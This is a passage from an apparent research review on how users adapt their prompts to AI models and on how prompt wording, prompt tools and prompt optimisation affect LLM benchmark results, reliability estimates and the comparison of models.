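For open-ended tasks such as logos, the preprint's appendix gives another formula, Q = ln(1 + (θ + s)x), which puts no upper limit on quality. Under this formula, a better model always makes more effort worthwhile. For a small improvement in the model, the prompting effect makes up k/(θ + s) of the gain. If k is close to zero, that share is tiny, which fits the logo result better than the first formula fits the copying result.

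The first formula is also hard to reconcile with a second finding. In both experiments, the gain from DALL-E 3 was more than twice as large among the weakest results as among the strongest, so the better model narrowed the differences between users. The model effect accounted for most of this narrowing. In the formula, however, the model effect can favour less skilled users only where the prompting effect is negative. Jahani and colleagues also use the formula to argue that adaptation favours skilled users, but their proof holds only when θs is above about 7.4k. In that range, all users reduce their effort after an upgrade, and adaptation favours skilled users only because they lose less quality by doing so. The experiments found no significant evidence that adaptation helped either group more.

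Another problem is that the formula treats adaptation as extra effort that would help with any model. In the first example, applying the new level of effort to the old model would raise quality from 0.25 to 0.39, a gain equal to nearly three quarters of the prompting effect. But when the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 users' copying prompts on DALL-E 2, the gain was only 0.0020, which was a quarter of the prompting effect and not distinguishable from zero. People had apparently learned to add details that only the newer model could use.

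Everyone had to write at least ten prompts within a time limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much effort people would choose to make. They also cover only one upgrade, between image generators that are now old. The formula is useful for separating the two effects, but it does not predict whether people will put more or less effort into their prompts as models improve.

### Do people get better with practice?

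Jahani and colleagues observed people for less than half an hour. The main evidence for longer periods comes from Anthropic, which analyses samples of conversations with its Claude models without revealing the text of individual conversations.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report in the Economic Index series, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was still about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, which suggests that easier tasks don't fully explain it. It was 4 points when the analysis also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more, while newer users more often handed over a whole task at once.

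People who had signed up earlier also wrote more sophisticated prompts. Anthropic estimates how many years of schooling someone would need to understand a prompt, and this figure rose by almost one year for each additional year since sign-up.

Learning from practice would produce this pattern, but it could also appear without any learning. Programmers and other technical users were among the first to sign up, and they may always have written more demanding prompts. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, and the data do not include them. Changes in the mix of users do affect the data. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average schooling level of prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years as more casual users arrived. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have recognised success more often when users stated their goals clearly. To measure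 how much people learn, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, including those who leave.

An earlier report in the series, *Economic primitives*, found that the schooling level of Claude's replies tends to match that of the prompts. Anthropic (2026) concludes that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI. However, schooling level measures how advanced a text is, not how good it is, so a good answer to a child's question, written in simple words, would score low.

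With coding agents, knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than knowledge of prompting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the field. Experts may write better instructions, or they may give the agent larger jobs because they can check the results.

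People who use agents heavily also have to adapt how they supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic employees' agents logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week. In response, employees have built tools that show them what their agents are doing. Anthropic uses its own products unusually heavily, so few other workplaces are likely to have reached this point.

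### Automatic rewriting

If detailed prompts work better, software could add the detail. OpenAI built this into DALL-E 3, where GPT-4 by default rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it, usually by adding detail or changing the structure. The third group in Jahani and colleagues' experiments used this default version and did not know that GPT-4 was rewriting their prompts.

When participants tried to copy a picture, having GPT-4 rewrite their prompts cut the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58% (95% interval, 40% to 76%). The similarity score fell by about 0.0095, slightly more than participants had gained by adapting their prompts. GPT-4 was not given the target picture, so its additions were guesses. If the target were an empty street and GPT-4 added pedestrians, the copy would get worse however carefully the participant had described the street. Hidden changes also make it harder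 for users to learn from the result, because they cannot tell which words produced it.

For logos, rewriting raised the gain by 3.2%, but the interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so rewriting may have made no difference. An extra detail is less likely to harm a logo because the brief leaves most of the design open.

The comparison probably understates the effect of rewriting. The researchers couldn't switch it off in the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, so they added a hidden instruction not to change the prompt, but GPT-4 sometimes rewrote the prompt anyway. The experiments also don't show whether rewriting saves effort. A person who writes three words and accepts the first good image might save a lot of time, but these participants had to keep going for ten prompts.

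### Checklists and clarifying questions

Software can guess missing details incorrectly, so another approach is to get them from the user. The user can use a checklist before sending the prompt or answer clarifying questions from the model afterwards.

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of prompting. The first was a short request such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The second used a checklist covering the role or rules for the model, the context (who the answer is for and why), and the format of the answer. In the third, the model asked one to three questions before answering. Three people, each using ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, ran summarising, planning, explaining and coding tasks and scored the answers out of eight.

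| Prompt | Average score | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Request improved with the checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Short request, then clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist helped most with coding, where it raised the average from 4.67 to 7.83. The short coding request was "Generate code for user input", which does not name a programming language. Checklist prompts were longer, but they used fewer tokens overall because the answers were shorter and more focused.

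For summarising, clarifying questions worked as well as the checklist, and slightly better with Claude. They barely helped with Grok. Its questions were often relevant, but its final answers sometimes strayed from the task.

Ghosh concludes that checklists reduce the user's effort, but without measuring how long they take to fill in. The user has to decide on a budget, a travel style and a format for the holiday plan before the first turn, which takes effort. The short requests also took only one turn because nobody tried to improve them after a weak answer. Real users would probably have taken more turns.

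The quality scores are also somewhat biased towards the structured prompts. The short requests were deliberately vague, and the people who ran the tests marked the answers themselves, knowing which prompt had produced each one. A quarter of the marks were for following stated requirements, and the checklist supplied more of them. The study is also small. It supports using a checklist when a request would otherwise be vague, but someone who already includes the necessary details would gain less.

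With clarifying questions, the user doesn't have to know in advance which details matter, an advantage these scores do not measure. Ghosh's testers knew the checklist and the tasks, whereas the patients in the medical studies often did not know which symptoms were important. A good question can make up for what the user doesn't know, but the model has to ask it, and most of the models did not do so in their first reply to the diabetic patient described earlier.

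### Tools that suggest or edit prompts

In a mixed-initiative tool, the user and the software take turns leading. In *PromptPilot*, Kim, Eun and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 273 people with little or no experience of language models. One group wrote all their own prompts. A second group received ready-made prompts for the task and suggested follow-ups. The third, mixed-initiative group could type a few keywords and have the software turn them into full prompts. For example, when someone planning a surprise party entered "80s Music, Retro, Instagram", the software suggested asking which 80s songs to play and how to give the decorations a retro look.

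Everyone explored a topic of their choice, planned a surprise party and designed an app for teenagers. Three people then rated the results out of ten:

| Who produced the prompts | Average quality | Average words in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Software suggested them | 7.5 | 63.7 |
| Software built them from the user's keywords | 7.4 | 53.7 |

The tools improved quality by about three points but did not save time. Participants took about 42 minutes for the three tasks, with no significant difference between the groups, and exchanged about four messages per task. Participants who had the tools did not find the system more satisfying or useful, but each participant used only one version and so had nothing to compare it with.

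A three-point difference is more than twice the standard deviation within any group, which is a large effect for a few suggested questions. The raters agreed closely with one another, but they scored the work of only 45 participants, 15 from each group. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might produce a decent party plan from a much vaguer prompt. The benefit may not be as large with current models, even if novices still find it hard to think of what to ask.

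Ready-made suggestions give users less control than prompts built from their own keywords, but people accepted them 2.3 times as often. They require less thought, but can lead everyone towards the same questions. Users who enter keywords must first decide what they care about, which may have made them choosier about the resulting prompts.

Editing tools help users correct a model's reasoning after it has responded. Users normally describe a mistake in another message, and the model may apologise and then repeat it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users correct the faulty step directly in the text, as they would in a shared document. The software marks the correction, removes the steps that followed it and sends the revised reasoning back to the model with the original question.

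On science and mathematics problems, this method raised the rate of successful corrections by over 25% and used about 40% fewer tokens than correcting the model in conversation. Users don't have to explain where the mistake is, but they still have to find it and know how to fix it. Token counts don't measure that work, which may take longer than typing the explanation would have.

### Is a text box the wrong interface?

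Some researchers think the underlying problem is prompting itself and that better prompting tools don't solve it. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, a 2024 opinion piece by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris in *Communications of the ACM*, calls prompting a poor interface that developers should phase out as quickly as possible.

Morris mainly argues that prompting only looks like ordinary language. When people talk, they pick up on tone and context, form an idea of what the other person means, and ask when they are unsure. They also understand a request despite a spelling mistake or an unusual synonym, either of which could change a model's answer. Image generators often responded better to strings of technical terms than to plain descriptions. Morris sees prompt engineers, prompt marketplaces, and software that secretly rewrites users' prompts as further evidence that ordinary users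 struggle with prompting.

Morris proposes several replacements for prompting. Menus and templates would show people what a system can do, so they could recognise an option instead of thinking of it themselves. Someone editing an image could sketch the change or move an object directly. Other systems could infer what the user wants from the situation, or ask about their preferences more actively than chatbots did in 2024.

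The main argument for keeping the text box is that people can type requests that a menu's designer did not anticipate. *ChatGPT does not have a user manual. Let's not create one* (2024) argues that an open mindset lets people discover new uses, and that advice on prompting dates quickly because it relies on what works with current models. In 2024, developers were already building prompting techniques into their products. For example, the search engine Perplexity could ask for more detail when a question was too vague.

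Morris accepts part of this argument, describing true natural language as "extremely expressive" and listing it among the desirable ways to work with AI. Morris objects to models that require special wording, but Dong and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5 showed that this problem has become smaller.

Better handling of wording does not help a user who leaves out an important fact or has not decided what they want. Menus and questions still work better in these cases. A form with fields for the budget, dates and number of travellers would have fixed much of what was wrong with "Plan a vacation in Europe", but it would be less useful to someone who wants to retrace a grandparent's journey from old letters. A company whose customers mostly make the same few requests can justify building a form, but it needs to include a text box for other requests.

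## Why may a result fail to hold for another user?

A benchmark score measures how well a model did on the evaluator's tasks and prompts. Other people have different tasks and word them differently, so the same model may work better or worse for them, and the best model for one person may not be the best for another. Experiments with medical messages, lay descriptions of symptoms and non-native English show that wording affects the answers. There is much less evidence on how often differences in wording change which model someone should use.

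### A formula for usefulness to one person

Schellaert and colleagues use the term human-centred generality for how useful a system is to a given person, over that person's own tasks and ways of prompting. They define it as a sum over every task t and every prompt p, where h is the person and M the model:

V(h, M) = Σ P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v(h, M, t, p)

- P(t | h) is how likely the person is to need task t.
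- P(p | t, h, M) is how likely the person is to write prompt p when they want that model to do that task.
- v(h, M, t, p) is how useful the result is to them, after subtracting the effort of prompting and checking and any harm from mistakes.

Someone who runs a benchmark replaces all three with choices of their own, and usually counts only whether the answer is right.

Under this definition, a model can have a capability that has no value for a particular person. If the person would never write the prompt that brings it out, that prompt has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

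The model appears in the second term because people write differently for different models, as they did in the image experiments described earlier. So the prompts someone writes for one model only imperfectly predict those they would write for another.

### Two users and two models

Suppose there is only one kind of task, and a result is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Model M succeeds on 90% of detailed prompts and 50% of bare ones. Model N succeeds on 75% of both. Ana writes detailed prompts 90% of the time, and Ben does so 20% of the time. With model M they can expect:

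Ana: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

Ben: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

| | Model M | Model N | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with only detailed prompts | 90% | 75% | M |
| Benchmark with half detailed, half bare prompts | 70% | 75% | N |
| Ana | 86% | 75% | M |
| Ben | 58% | 75% | N |

A benchmark that uses only detailed prompts ranks M first, which is wrong for Ben. Adding bare prompts and averaging the results ranks N first, but M is still the better choice for Ana and anyone else who writes detailed prompts more than 62.5% of the time. At 62.5%, the two models score equally (50 + 40 × 0.625 = 75).

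Ben could also make every prompt detailed. He would then get 90% from M, 15 points more than he gets from N. If a detailed prompt takes him a minute longer than a bare one, he would spend an extra 0.8 minutes per request on average, or about 5.3 minutes for each additional success (0.8 / 0.15). Switching to M is worthwhile if a failure takes up more of his time than that, and if he knows which details to include, as participants in the medical trials often did not.

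### Small changes to medical messages

The example assumes that people's wording habits affect how well a model does. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this on patients' messages by changing details that should make no medical difference.

The researchers took about 200 messages from a set about cancer patients and a medical forum on Reddit, and edited each in nine ways. Spelling mistakes and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little computer experience. Uncertain language represented patients anxious about their health, and colourful language represented patients with a dramatic manner. Four models replied to the messages. One of them, Llama 3 8B, also labelled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

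The table covers the advice on managing at home. A model's advice can vary between runs of the same message, so the researchers subtracted the rate of change they found when they reran the original message. The figures are percentage points above that rate.

| Edit | Advice changed | Advice wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
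| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Spelling mistakes | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have roughly offset the new mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed that more patients who needed care were told to stay at home.

The same typing habit can also cause more errors for one group than another. When Gourabathina and colleagues inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The researchers then removed every mention of gender, had the models infer each patient's gender from the remaining text, and found similar gaps between patients inferred to be female and those inferred to be male.

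A second test gave models 1,333 exam-style cases, either as written or as conversations with a simulated patient. Every edit lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The drops were oddly similar, with writing everything in capitals lowering accuracy about as much as misspelling words or swapping the patient's gender. The models may do worse on any text that differs from the standard version, but something common to all the edited cases, such as how the software processed them, could also have lowered the scores.

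A small model or a simple program, rather than real patients, produced the edited messages. The writing of someone with limited English differs in more ways than misplaced spaces. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old. The researchers say they aimed to show that advice changes, not that a particular edit will always push it in a particular direction.

### Would a doctor react to the wording too?

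If doctors also respond to a patient's manner, the models may only be copying them. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had four models and 36 medical students judge 800 original and edited texts. They conclude that a patient's gender and style affect models' decisions more than people's. AI-written case summaries, however, affected the students more.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks because the comparison may reflect the models' caution more than their sensitivity to wording. The researchers measured stability with mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to the original text reduces uncertainty about the answer to the edited one. This is always low for a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, and these models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommended it in 1% of cases and never changed its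 answer would score 0.08 bits. A student who recommended it in half the cases and changed 10% of each kind of answer after the edit would score 0.53 bits.

### Patients' words and doctors' words

*Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026), a study in ear, nose and throat medicine, used newer models and a more realistic difference in wording. Researchers took the cases of 80 outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 cases from published reports. They described each case to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in formal medical terms and again in lay language, and two specialists graded the replies. Replies to the lay versions scored lower for medical history, symptoms and the main diagnosis.

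Yesil writes that patients' descriptions "slash" accuracy, but gives only a p-value below 0.001 for the difference. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value doesn't show how large the drop was. The article's two accuracy figures, 54.6% and 28.7%, are for moderately complex and complex cases, not for doctors' and patients' descriptions. A doctor's description may also include facts that a patient wouldn't think to mention, which could explain part of the difference.

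People who know a subject can also get more from a model by adding context. In *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care*, Vaira and colleagues (2025) put 24 questions on head and neck surgery to ChatGPT-4o, with and without a structured prompt. The structured prompt stated who was asking and why, what role the model should take, how technical the answer should be, and the exact question. It raised the median rating that experienced surgeons gave the answers from 24 to 27.5.

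Both studies found a gap like model M's between detailed and bare prompts, but neither establishes that the gap changes which model a person should choose. It would do so only if lay wording lowered some models' scores more than others'. If it lowered every model's score by ten points, patients would get worse answers than doctors but should still choose the same model.

### Writing in a second language

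Schellaert and colleagues list switching to a foreign language as one way people adapt to AI systems. Many users write in English because models handle it well, even if they would express themselves better in their first language.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how this affects the responses they get. They took real users' Chinese writing requests, such as editing a text or drafting a message, and had a model translate each one into English of varying quality. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each at four levels from very poor to excellent. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models and had another model rate the responses on a five-point scale.

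Raising a feature by one level improved the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the feature. If each step has the same effect, going from the lowest level to the highest adds 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. For someone with weak English, a better-written prompt could therefore improve the response as much as using a much larger model.

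The models seldom repeated the user's spelling and grammar mistakes, but their writing reflected the user's weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This matters most to people who use a model because they find writing in English hard. Someone who uses simple, disorganised English to ask for a formal letter may get one that has no errors but is plainer and less well organised than a fluent writer would get.

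Language explains only part of the difference. For the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas vague or off-topic, so those prompts probably lost information as well as polish. Content and mechanics were the two features with the largest effects, and the effect of mechanics is harder to explain by lost information. People who checked 100 translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so most of the content survived.

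The ratings are also rough. The rating model's scores correlated at 0.55 with human raters' scores, and in a second analysis, better grammar was associated with worse responses. The experiment covered only first replies. Real users can explain themselves again, though this takes more time.

A user's dialect may also affect whether a result holds. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research in which models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. That association is harmful in itself, but it doesn't show how often speakers of the dialect get wrong answers.

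### Reliability under stated conditions of use

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that AI evaluators should adopt the approach software engineers have used for decades to deal with differences between users. In engineering, reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. An operational profile describes those conditions as a probability distribution over the requests and circumstances that a system meets in actual use. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

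The benefit of removing a fault depends on how often it causes failures. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as removing 100 of those rare faults (100 / 5,000 = 0.02).

Zhao therefore separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail. Benchmarks made of deliberately difficult questions are closer to the first kind. They help developers find weaknesses, but a model that fails 40% of such questions may fail far less often, or more often, on a particular person's requests.

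The mix of tasks alone can change a model's accuracy substantially. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, they could expect about 84% accuracy, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 62%. These mixes are invented, as were those in the original evaluation.

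Wording adds a second layer, since a model may succeed on one version of a request and fail on another. An assessor therefore has to know how often people make each request, P(d), and how often they word it in each way, K(x | d). If F(x) is the chance that the model fails on wording x, then in simplified form:

chance of failure = Σ P(d) × K(x | d) × F(x)

Experiments on prompt sensitivity mostly measure F. Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point spread between layouts, which shows that F can vary widely within one task. Calculating how many failures this causes also requires K, the share of people who use the bad layouts.

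Zhao's approach has nearly the same structure as Schellaert and colleagues' formula, but it counts failures and leaves out the user's effort. Another difference is that K does not depend on the model. If people change their prompts when a new version arrives, the old profile no longer describes them, so Zhao proposes repeating the assessment after any such change.

### Which failures count?

A reliability claim must also specify what counts as a failure. Zhao's example is a customer-support system that answers questions about bills. The claim would cover one company's customers, one version of the system and one complete conversation, and would put the chance of a serious failure below 2.5%. Serious failures might include wrong advice about a bill or telling a customer that the company has settled a dispute when it hasn't. The claim must also specify whether passing the customer to a human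 counts as success.

Older research shows why one must also decide how to handle refusals. According to Zhao, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (L. Zhou et al., 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often and less sensitive to the prompt, but they declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People who checked the answers overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions.

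Users who expected a model to decline tasks that were too hard for it would have had less warning from the instruction-trained versions. The same error rate also does more harm to beginners than to specialists. A specialist may notice a plausible mistake and lose a minute, while a beginner who makes the same request may act on it.

Zhao presents a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the whole method. The method suits the billing system better than a general chatbot, because a company can record what its customers ask about and how they phrase it, whereas people use a general chatbot for a vast range of tasks, many of them private. Small groups of users may produce too few records for precise estimates. A low average failure rate also does not make a system safe, because an attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users rarely enter.

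### Could one common set of prompts serve everyone?

An evaluator might object that most users ask for similar things in similar ways, and that a separate evaluation for each of them would be impossible. Schellaert and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a fixed set of tasks and prompts, or an average over a stated population, can make sense as long as evaluators make clear whose use it represents.

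*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures how much people's prompts overlap, using WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their data. The paper's similarity measure is close to 1 when two sets of prompts are practically indistinguishable and close to 0 when they have little in common.

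They also trained small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Each test compared the model's responses with those of a copy trained on prompts from the same source as the test. An AI judge chose the better response or declared a tie.

| Sets of prompts | Similarity | Lost to the opponent | Beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 | – | – |
| Early or late, light or heavy users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
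| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different places, such as California and Tokyo | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

These figures count against the objection, but less than they seem to. The loss rates come from small models trained on a narrow set of prompts, not the general chatbots most people use. The similarity between prompts does not explain the loss rates well. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the models lost about twice as often across user groups as across months. The loss rate across places may partly reflect language, because one of the researchers' examples from Paris is in French even though they meant to keep only English prompts.

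More importantly, the similarity measure does not separate what people ask for from how they ask. A novelist and a programmer would write very different prompts even if the prompts were equally clear and detailed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes one way to separate the two, which is to compare the wording of a user's requests for one kind of task with the wording in a random sample of that user's other conversations. If they differ no more than random samples differ from each other, the user probably words all requests in the same style.

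Some evidence supports a common set. Differences in style seem to matter less for some newer models. In *COMPASS* (2025), a test of agents that look for the best option within a user's constraints, GPT-5 performed more consistently than the other models across nine communication styles. GPT-5 was also the least affected by rewording in the instruction-following test described earlier. When people used chatbots to answer MMLU questions, GPT-4o's lead over a much smaller model shrank but did not disappear. Differences between users may erase a lead of two or three points, but a large lead can remain despite many such differences.

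To settle the question, researchers would need people from different groups to attempt the same tasks with several models, writing their own prompts for each. They could then calculate each model's lead for each group. In the invented example, M leads N by 11 points for Ana and trails by 17 for Ben. A common set would be good enough for choosing a model if real groups differed no more than random halves of one group, but not if the order of the models often reversed, as it does for Ana and Ben. The researchers would also need to record how often each group needs each task, since a reversal on a rarely needed task would hardly matter.

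Existing chat logs can provide only part of this. WildChat identifies people by IP address, which several people may share, and most requests went to only one model. Researchers could run the recorded prompts on other models, but would miss any changes people would have made to their prompts for those models.

Evaluators who use a common set of prompts can also report separate scores for different kinds of prompt. If an evaluator published M's results as 90% for detailed prompts and 50% for bare ones, Ana and Ben could each work out which model suits them from a rough idea of how they write prompts.

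## How should an evaluation choose, sample and report its prompts?

The right prompts depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. To estimate the most damage a model could do, an evaluator should search hard for prompts that bring out its best performance. To forecast how useful the model will be to ordinary people, the evaluator needs prompts like the ones those people write. Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison between models uses the same prompt for every model or each model's best one. For any of these purposes, a score from a single prompt can be much less certain than it looks.

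### Matching prompts to the purpose

| Purpose | Prompts | Main figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Upper estimate of a dangerous ability | The strongest the evaluator can find, with tools and repeated attempts | The best score, and how it grew with effort |
| Forecast of everyday usefulness | Those the intended users write, in realistic proportions | The average, and the spread between users |
| Comparison of models | One common set, or equal tuning for every model | Each model's lead, and how uncertain it is |

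Elicitation is deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance. Even when done well, it gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because a better prompt may exist. Suppose the best score on a hacking test is 40% after trying one prompt, 52% after ten and 60% after a hundred. The score is still rising, so 60% is a poor estimate of the maximum. If the scores were 40%, 59% and 60%, the evaluator would have better grounds for stopping. Even then, an attacker might retrain the model or give it better tools, so a safety decision needs some margin above the best score.

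To forecast everyday use, an evaluator should use prompts like those ordinary users write, because expert prompts would overstate the results most people get. The evaluator should weight these prompts by an operational profile, the mix of requests that the system will receive in use.

### The same prompt or each model's best?

When an evaluation gives every model the same prompt, only the model changes. Anyone can repeat the test, and no developer gains from employing better prompt writers. But a prompt that suits one model can handicap another, and companies often adjust their prompts to the model they use.

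In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators choosing a model for an application should optimise the prompt for each candidate. They tested five anonymised models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five business datasets. GPT-4o repeatedly criticised and rewrote each model's instructions, and the software kept a new version only if it scored higher on validation questions.

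They compared the rankings before and after optimisation with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.23, which means that about four of the ten pairs formed by the five models changed order on average. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each optimisation only once. The ranking hardly changed on an easy task, sorting requests to a digital assistant into three categories.

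Much of the benefit of tuning may come from one instruction that every model could share. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, reran seven benchmarks from Stanford's HELM with six models and several kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt, no request for reasoning | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a different template | 61.4% |
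| With a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| With automatically optimised examples or instructions | 66.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons without being asked, gained the least. On a test of medical calculations, it led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the usual prompt. When both models were asked to reason, they nearly tied, with Claude at 35.3% and o3-mini at 34.2%. A shared prompt that let every model reason would therefore have removed most of o3-mini's advantage without separate tuning.

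Aali and colleagues also report that the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. That figure may be somewhat high, because they picked the best of five scores on the same questions they used to rank the models.

### Do optimised prompts work on other models?

If one optimised prompt worked well for every model, evaluators would only need to tune it once. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested this with newer models. They divided 1,118 chess puzzles equally between tuning and testing, and applied six optimisers to eight models. Every model started with the instruction to find "the single best move".

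Four of the eight models improved significantly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 33.9%, overtaking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark. No optimiser raised Luna's average, so it stayed at 31.7%, while Muse Spark's best average was 32.7%. Scores varied enough over three runs that Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark could be chance.

The researchers then gave each model prompts tuned for the others. Across 49 such pairings, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models. The prompt tuned for Jev, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy for all seven. It took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself produced.

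A model's "best prompt" also depends on which optimiser searches for it and how. One optimiser cut Luna's accuracy to 23.2%, while two others found nothing better than the original prompt. Some of the optimisers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to propose changes, which might have favoured Flash Lite, another Google model. That probably doesn't explain Flash Lite's improvement, because its score rose almost as much with two optimisers that only added solved examples and didn't use Gemini 3.5 Flash.

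Tuning can also fail to carry over to another deployment of the same kind of system. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company EPAM, one configuration change improved the sorting of user requests by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points on another and had no effect on a third. Grynets and colleagues recommend recording which system a prompt was tuned for alongside the result.

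### Choosing a fair rule

Giving every model the same prompt measures how well each one handles that prompt, while tuning a prompt for each model also measures the effects of the optimiser and the amount of tuning. A company that will tune its prompts should compare tuned models, but one whose customers type their own requests should not. A public leaderboard can report both kinds of result if every model gets the same number of tuning attempts. Tuning prompts for only some of the models is unfair. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that it could move a model up their leaderboard while its rivals kept their default prompts.

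The choice of rule matters most when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with a generic prompt, its current prompt and a more specific one. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Using one sensible prompt for every model may therefore be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models with similar scores.

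### How uncertain is a score from one prompt?

Suppose a model's scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points across all the prompts an evaluator cares about. The evaluator tests it on 1,000 questions, and it gets about 70% right. The limited number of questions adds a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. With V prompts, the total is:

standard error = √(5²/V + 1.45²)

| Prompts | Questions | Standard error |
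|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

If an evaluation uses only one prompt, asking ten times as many questions hardly improves the estimate, because the error from the choice of prompt stays the same. An evaluator who ignored that error would report a 95% interval of about ±3 points when it should be about ±10.

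Using ten prompts does not have to take ten times as much computing. The evaluator can ask 100 of the questions with each prompt, for 1,000 answers in all, and still get a standard error of about 2.1 points.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those that matter. If one colleague wrote all ten in the same style, the 2.1 points apply only to prompts in that style. It also assumes that a prompt affects all questions alike. If one prompt helps with mathematics and hurts with law, the standard deviation measured on one mix of questions will not hold for a different mix.

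Comparing two models requires the standard deviation of the gap between their scores across prompts, because a prompt that lowers both scores by five points leaves the gap unchanged. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, separates effects that change the order of the rated items from those that shift all the scores together. Only the first kind matters for a comparison. If one model's lead over another has a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts, testing both with the same ten prompts reduces the error from prompt choice to 0.95 points (3/√10).

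The 5 points in the example would be too high for some tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, average accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimate and questions for about 80%, so adding questions was the better use of money until no more were available. After that, spending the rest of the budget on more prompts cut the error to about half the error with a single prompt.

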